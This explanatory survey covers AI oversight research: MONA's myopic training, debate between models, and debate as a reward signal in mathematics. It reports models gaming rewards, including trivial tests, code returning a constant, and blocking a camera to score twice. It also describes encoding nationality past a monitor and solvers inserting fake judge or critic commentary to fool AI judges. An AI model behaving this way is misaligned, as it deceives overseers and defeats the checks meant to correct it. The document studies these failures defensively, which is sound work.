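An overseer who can't define a plan's goal mathematically can still judge whether the plan looks good. Some researchers propose training models on that judgement alone, before anyone knows how the plan turns out. AlphaGo's self-play training did the opposite and rewarded only the result of the game. A model trained on approval gets little reward for a plan if the overseer can't see why it would work, whether the plan is brilliant or a cheat.

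### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made a general case for this approach. They argued for dividing a task into parts that people understand and supervising each step. In the short term, they said, this lets people use AI for work whose results they can't readily check, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, they argued, it avoids training powerful systems to game the measures used to judge their results.

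A commenter on Ought's post thought that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the desired outcome more carefully. That is good advice for hurricane forecasts, which can soon be checked, but it helps less with a policy whose effects take thirty years to appear.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, favoured a version in which people don't need to understand the model's working. Suppose a company asks a model to find a cheaper way to make lidar, a laser sensor used in some self-driving cars. The model works in a sealed environment, perhaps for hours, then proposes one action in the outside world, such as an email to a supplier. Auditors stop some proposals and score them before anyone carries them out. Each score affects only the work done since the previous proposal. If the model were trained on results instead, an email that got a lower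 price by deceiving the supplier would earn more reward, and training would encourage more deception.

This only loosely counts as supervising the process, since each proposal comes from hours of unsupervised work. The auditors' scores also train the model to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky replies that a habit of overselling proposals is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing money or influence in the outside world.

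A more serious worry is that the unsupervised hours reward skill at planning, inventing strategies and predicting what auditors will like. If a model with those skills also developed aims of its own, it could propose a step that looks harmless but begins a plan the auditors never see. Scoring proposals before their results are known removes one way training could produce such aims, but there may be others.

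### Credit that stops after one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops and tests a training method based on this idea. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training ignores the rewards that come after an action. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer rewards the action partly for the good they expect it to do later.

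Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for what the model does afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the task turns out.

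In one experiment in *MONA*, a model reads a description of a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, then writes code to pass them. Each test gives an input and the expected output. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The code's score depends on how many of the tests it passes, and this score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

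Suppose the problem is to sort a list. Thorough tests would include jumbled lists, repeated numbers and an empty list. Trivial tests might ask ten times for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so code that returns its input unchanged passes them all. Say that either set of tests earns 0.09, and that the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and 100% of the trivial ones. Say also that the overseer expects thorough tests to lead to better code and gives them another 0.05. With γ = 1, the model's choice of tests gets this credit:

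| Tests | rᴵ | rᴬ | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write trivial tests, because the later reward for the code outweighs the overseer's bonus for thorough tests. MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. Process rewards like those used in mathematics don't solve this problem by themselves. If training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the model gets the most reward by following a process that looks good and sets up a high final score.

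The real experiment had no bonus for thorough tests, so MONA would have given both sets the same credit, or slightly more to the trivial tests if they were easier to write correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, a model that maximises step rewards will get a worse final outcome if those rewards rank a worse action above the best one, and may get one if they rank the two equally. The incentives alone therefore couldn't guarantee that MONA would produce good tests.

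### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, training it on 649 problems and keeping 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at programming, so they told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it was writing the sorted-list test ten times and returning the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant.

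This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. The MONA model also tried trivial tests during training but didn't learn to favor them. It probably kept writing varied tests because it had tended to from the start and training didn't discourage this.

MONA can't prevent a hack that fits within one step. For example, once the tests exist, the model can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. A small penalty for long code discouraged this. A developer has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and nobody knows how small that would be for a model much more capable than people.

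The second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model summarised each application, then decided whether to approve the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

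Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored well above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The summary evidently carried information about nationality into the decision in a form the monitor missed. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

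In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide the information. Removing a penalty on stated reasons may therefore not be enough to make a model state them.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The model gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, for up to 50 moves. The researchers wanted it to push in just one box, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the model can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, then push in the first. Using all 50 moves subtracts only 0.5, so pushing in the second box always increases the total reward.

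*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the camera trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed the trick from a model that initially used it every time, which is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards as well as what the model happens to try.

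The overseer in this experiment unrealistically knew the value of every move, because the researchers calculated its forecasts from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When they added random errors to the forecasts, the model needed credit for more of its later rewards to do the task well, but the researchers still found settings that avoided the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a task in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the models to collude. It didn't, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

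### Discoveries that nobody approves

MONA's main drawback is that it also discourages good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA. In the earlier comparison of ordinary, novel and cheating strategies, if the overseer's forecasts matched their approval, MONA would select the ordinary strategy, avoiding the cheat but also missing the better, novel strategy.

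Whether this is a good trade depends on how often an incomprehensible strategy turns out to be a hack, and how much harm the hack does. Suppose a good discovery does 1 unit of good and an undetected hack does 10 units of harm. Allowing strategies the overseer can't follow then does more good than harm, on average, only if fewer than one in eleven of those the model learns are hacks. Hacks may be common among learned strategies even if they are rare among all possible ones, because training selects for high measured reward and a successful hack often scores higher than honest work. In Go, the rules make the result very hard to fake, so there is little reason to give up unexpected moves. But an AI running a company's finances may have many ways to make its results look better than they are.

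Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the models of 2025, because those models could do only limited harm and developers could usually find and fix their hacks. They made an exception for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.

Approving plans in advance limits a model less than it first appears to, because an overseer can approve a better plan than they could devise. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose an expert scores each possible action by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so a model that picks the highest-scoring action every time does at least as well as the expert, and often better. A model that only imitated the expert could at best match the expert. The proof assumes that the expert's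 forecasts are accurate, though, and an expert who mistakes a good action for a bad one will give it a low score.

The overseer can also get help. The model might explain its proposal, other models might argue for and against it, or a research team might spend weeks studying it. Explanations are risky because they give the model another way to make a bad action look good. The overseer can also safely look at an action's immediate result, such as the page that loads after a click. This would catch many simple mistakes without rewarding the model for what happens much later.

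A developer can also compromise by crediting an action with the next few rewards and using the overseer's forecast for everything after that. On the grid, looking further ahead generally improved performance but made the camera trick more likely. When the trick took more moves to set up, the model could safely look further ahead. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many moves the shortest hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

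Looking less far ahead isn't always safer, because the first step of a hack may look good by itself. It can also be more effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a model that considers only the next reward ends up with 91 points and one that considers the next two ends up with −91. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's concern that a model trained myopically could still learn to pursue goals over many steps, even though its training didn't reward planning ahead.

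### Letting results back in

Overseers would forecast more accurately if they could see what an action led to, but letting them see it can bring the hacks back. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ask whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
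| Predict its value if the model continues | Rewards actions that only look useful |
| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without warning that it comes from a hack |
| Finish the task personally and see the result | The model can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the model finish in a simulator | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
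| Let the model finish in the real world | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method. A prediction market could fail in the loan task because traders might notice the hidden information about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction.

Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to the fourth method on the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model that didn't change during training, let it make the decision, and used the result as the summary's approval. The summarising model soon learned to influence the other model's decisions, and nationality affected the outcome again. Training still credited each action for only one step, but that credit now depended on what happened later.

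Heath studied another kind of imperfect overseer, one that has to learn what to approve of. On the grid task, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the model never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the overseer's forecasts were exact.

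This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The model usually failed at the task, and a model that can't push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the model's performance, bring back the camera-blocking trick, or both. Heath left tests of approval based on how the task turned out for future work.

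Heath's classifiers also needed labelled examples of the camera trick. A program can supply those labels on a small grid where the researchers already know the trick. MONA is meant for tasks where the overseer might not recognise a hack even after seeing it, so nobody could label the examples reliably.

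## Debate: can a weaker judge pick the better argument?

An overseer who can't see why a plan would work can ask another model to look for flaws in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method based on this idea. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who can know much less than either model, decides which of them has said the most useful true things. Only one model can win, so each earns reward by exposing the other's mistakes.

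The method depends on whether, in Irving and colleagues' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as something to test, and later experiments have had mixed results.

### One line through a tree

Suppose a chess model recommends moving White's queen to Black's back row, where a rook can take it. Black's king is on the same row, boxed in by three of its own pawns. The opposing model objects that Black will take the queen. The first model replies that White's rook then takes Black's rook, giving checkmate. The queen move was right if the king then has no free square and no Black piece can block the check or capture the rook. Any judge who knows the rules can verify that, even one who would never have found the move.

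The full case for a chess move is a tree that branches at every possible reply. Positions in Kim and colleagues' puzzles have an average of 27 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead gives about 27⁶, or 387 million, lines of play. The judge sees only one of them in the debate. That line can represent the rest because each side chooses its best move at every turn. If Black had a better defence, a strong enough opponent would have played it.

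Arguments in words branch in the same way. A debater supports a claim with several smaller claims, and the opponent attacks the one that looks weakest. The debater then defends that claim with smaller ones, until the two reach a point the judge can settle. The opponent can win by refuting one point, because the judge will see only one branch. When the evidence is uncertain, the debaters state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. Both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force anyone to lie.

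### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues describe how a judge who can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime could settle a dispute over how many primes are in a large range. Suppose a debater claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The debater must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if the debater's figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The debater might claim that 1,001 is prime, and the judge can check that it equals 7 × 11 × 13. Counting the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits.

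A judge working alone can reliably reward correct answers only when they are easy to check, as in the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can reward correct answers to any problem in the class PSPACE. PSPACE includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

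The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong, so it must be able to count the primes in that half. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. In practice, training would also have to produce close to perfect play.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. One program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing up to six pixels to a weak image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six pixels the debaters chose. Accuracy was 74.4% when the program arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. The programs couldn't misreport pixels, so all the evidence the judge saw was true.

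### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers and changed what they meant by a word, and Barnes and Christiano found new rules to stop this. But a dishonest debater could also often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

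They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows it has prime factors, but finding them is vastly harder. A dishonest debater claims it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number. The opponent can only insist there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

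Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who might realise that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, and one of them is false. If the honest debater has to guess where the error is and the debate covers only one step, the chance of exposing it is 1 in 1,000. Checking 100 random steps would still miss it 90% of the time. An honest argument with 1,000 sound steps would look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step examined in either argument would hold up.

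A judge could reject all such arguments, but honest experts sometimes need them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could demonstrate in a reasonable time using steps a layperson could check. An expert's concepts, which the expert may trust from long experience, can keep an argument short. Without them, the argument may become so long that even the expert can't find errors in it. A model with better concepts than its overseer would face the same difficulty.

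### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out their reasoning in full. A debater defending a long legal contract would set out every step of the case for it, and people could check all the steps if they had enough time. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

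*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that a person could judge may be far too long for a model to write out, even when the model's own working is short. The natural solution is to explore only part of the long version, but this brings back the problem of obfuscation.

### Putting odds on each claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give the two models different jobs in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The estimator can therefore do its job without finding the error, as long as it gives probabilities that the prover can't successfully challenge.

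Suppose the prover falsely claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither model can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

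0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The lie earns nothing, although nobody has found the factor.

The estimator could also use this rule against an honest prover, by casting a little doubt on many true claims. The honest prover is therefore sure to win only with an argument that small doubts can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

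the chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, one error breaks the argument, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 64 for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 100.

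The method protects against false arguments even when they are unstable, but it also rejects true arguments that are too unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither method would help if an unfamiliar strategy depended on a long chain of exact conditions that nobody can yet write in Lean.

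Their guarantee has other limits. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so each claim has to split into only a few parts. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to train one, because its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

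### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can get even a small final check wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions one model and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its answers. Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a claim must pass 20 checks and the person gets each one right 98% of the time, a true claim will pass only about 67% of the time.

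A debate needs fewer checks, but a dishonest debater can steer it towards points that the judge gets wrong. If a judge is mistaken about a random 2% of points, an argument with 100 points has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

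### Earlier experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate made both human and model judges more accurate. Some of that gain probably came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and often did little better than having the judge answer without help.

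In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated that overseers using debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger, and less often against even stronger systems. In chess, a player with a 400-point Elo advantage would score about 91%.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer. Both then make two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Because the critic can agree, neither copy has to argue against its own assessment. In the consultancy condition, the first model defends its answer without a critic.

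The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which asks a solver to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. For correct answers, the F1 score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of approved answers that are correct and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the matching score for wrong answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because its score for spotting wrong answers is zero.

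The last two columns of the table, taken from reviews of transcripts, show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
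| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the other two changes aren't. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. In all three successful pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

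Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it.

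The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, but only some succeeded, so this advantage isn't enough on its own. Both parts of the condition were met in the successful pairings and neither was met in the others, so the study can't separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

One critique gave almost all of the benefit. In 94–99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate. The critic's opening often gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Once the judge had checked it, further argument rarely changed the verdict. A second independent consultant on the code problems didn't close the gap, because it added advocacy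 but no independent check.

With the critic's help, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own. A trainer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly, with much the same result. The judge matters when the critic might lie, but no training rewarded these critics for deceiving the judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a competent critic can help a weaker judge, but much weaker evidence that the judge could catch a dishonest critic.

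### People judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can change mistaken beliefs. Their study covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, with ten specific questions on each. They collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their subject.

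Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). These percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 afterwards. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%, p = 1.0).

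The improvement with debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. People guessing at random would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is also weaker than it might seem from the two p-values. The final accuracies differ by about 9 points with a standard error of about 8, and the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong. If the answer was wrong half the time, a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the consultant defend its own answer.

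Assigning sides lets researchers measure whether people can recognise the truth when one model has to argue against it. But it doesn't show which side a model would argue for if it were rewarded for winning. It might also make debate look more effective than it is, if the model argues less persuasively for statements it can identify as false.

Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

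Results for model judges varied widely. The table shows accuracy before and after debate when the researchers hadn't given the models any false beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
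| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Many of these models probably already had the facts, so a debate could add little. Gemma may have been too weak to judge the arguments. Carro and colleagues also told some models to start from a false belief about the subject. In that condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A developer who replaced human judges with cheaper models would therefore need to test whether debate helps those models.

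### When the last step needs the missing concept

Both 2026 studies used questions with short answers that somebody could check. One failing input shows that a program is wrong, and a judge who knows how to run programs can confirm the failure. The participants in Carro's study lacked facts, but they could understand the statements they had to choose between. Neither study tested a judge who lacked a concept needed to understand the better argument.

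A judge can sometimes decide a debate fairly without understanding every concept in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements about "functors" and disagree about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still check the logic, because the debaters agree on the premises and the judge can follow the rules for using the word.

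This method works less well for AlphaZero's bishop detour. One debater says that provoking the pawn move weakens Black's king, and the other says that the pawn move is harmless and the detour wastes time. They could play on until somebody wins, but a single game is weak evidence about one quiet move. The first debater could instead claim that White won 600 of 1,000 games in which Black's king was weakened this way. If the opponent disputed the count, halving the set of games about ten times would narrow the dispute to the result of one game, which the judge can look up. But if the opponent says that the king in that game wasn't really weak, the judge needs the concept they lack to decide who is right.

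A judge in that position may prefer the direct bishop move, even though the debater defending the detour told the truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated arguments may depend on ideas that a debater can't convince the judge to accept. The debater could try to teach the judge first, as researchers did with the grandmasters, but that is slow and may fail.

Irving and colleagues also propose that the judge reward a debater who shows that the debate can't settle the question. This is safer than rewarding a convincing mistake, but the model that found the better move would still lose.

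## Debate as a training signal in mathematics

In most earlier debate experiments, the debating models didn't learn from the judge's verdicts. When they do learn, training can reward them for exploiting any mistake the judge makes regularly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply another model's reward.

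### How the game works

The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a competition for strong American high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. To imitate tasks for which nobody has an answer key, the researchers withheld the correct answers from debate training and used them only to measure progress.

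One model plays two roles under different instructions. As the solver, it reasons privately and then writes a solution. As the critic, it reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles at once.

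Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the solver against the judge alone, and with rewarding it for matching the correct answers. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects.

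Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation between acceptance and correctness is about 0.61. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, although the solver is no better at mathematics, and the correlation falls to 0.20.

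### Without a critic

Something similar happened when the solver trained against the judge alone. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily less reliable. The solver had learned to add commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

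In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The judge accepted the solver's answer of 128. The solver had also written "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the critic by name, though no critic was taking part.

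In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found the same pattern with much smaller models and school mathematics. When a 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained against a judge of the same size, the judge's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 78% to 99%, while the solver's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy ended where it had started. Even this larger judge accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Rewarding the same solver for correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the judge's reward was the problem.

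Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang asked whether the gap between the two matters or only the quality of the judge. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its solver was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap were what mattered. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were fooled less badly. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as their solvers. But a developer who keeps the same judge shouldn't assume the judge is safe just because the model being trained is small.

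### With a critic

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table shows peak accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the judge-alone score as the baseline, the performance gap recovered is

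(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than the ordering. The top figure comes from a single training run. If its true peak were at the lower end of the reported range, 75.85%, the share recovered would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but note that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed or fail together.

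A two-point gain is small, and it matters more in practice that the accuracy lasts. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably stop training too early or too late, so they couldn't count on getting the 72.6% in the table from the judge alone.

Some of the stability may come from gentler training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so it had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Still, it reached a higher peak accuracy than the solver trained without a critic, and stayed near that level for about the last 60% of training. Its late solutions also lacked the impersonations, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Running the judge-only version for longer at the lower learning rate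 would show how much the critic contributed.

One transcript shows how a critique could help. The problem reduced to finding the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers that meet certain conditions. The solver used a condition that any such numbers must satisfy, took the most extreme case it allowed, and got about 15.86. The critic objected that no three positive numbers produce that case. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough that a rough numerical check might have missed the error.

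Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because it chose on grounds other than correctness. When the solver wrote short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Short steps had helped OpenAI's human labellers, but they did not stop a solver trained against this judge from fooling it.

### A weaker judge and another round

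Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer solve most problems itself. Hacking began sooner. A critic helped, but the judge did best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With this extra round, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with one critique.

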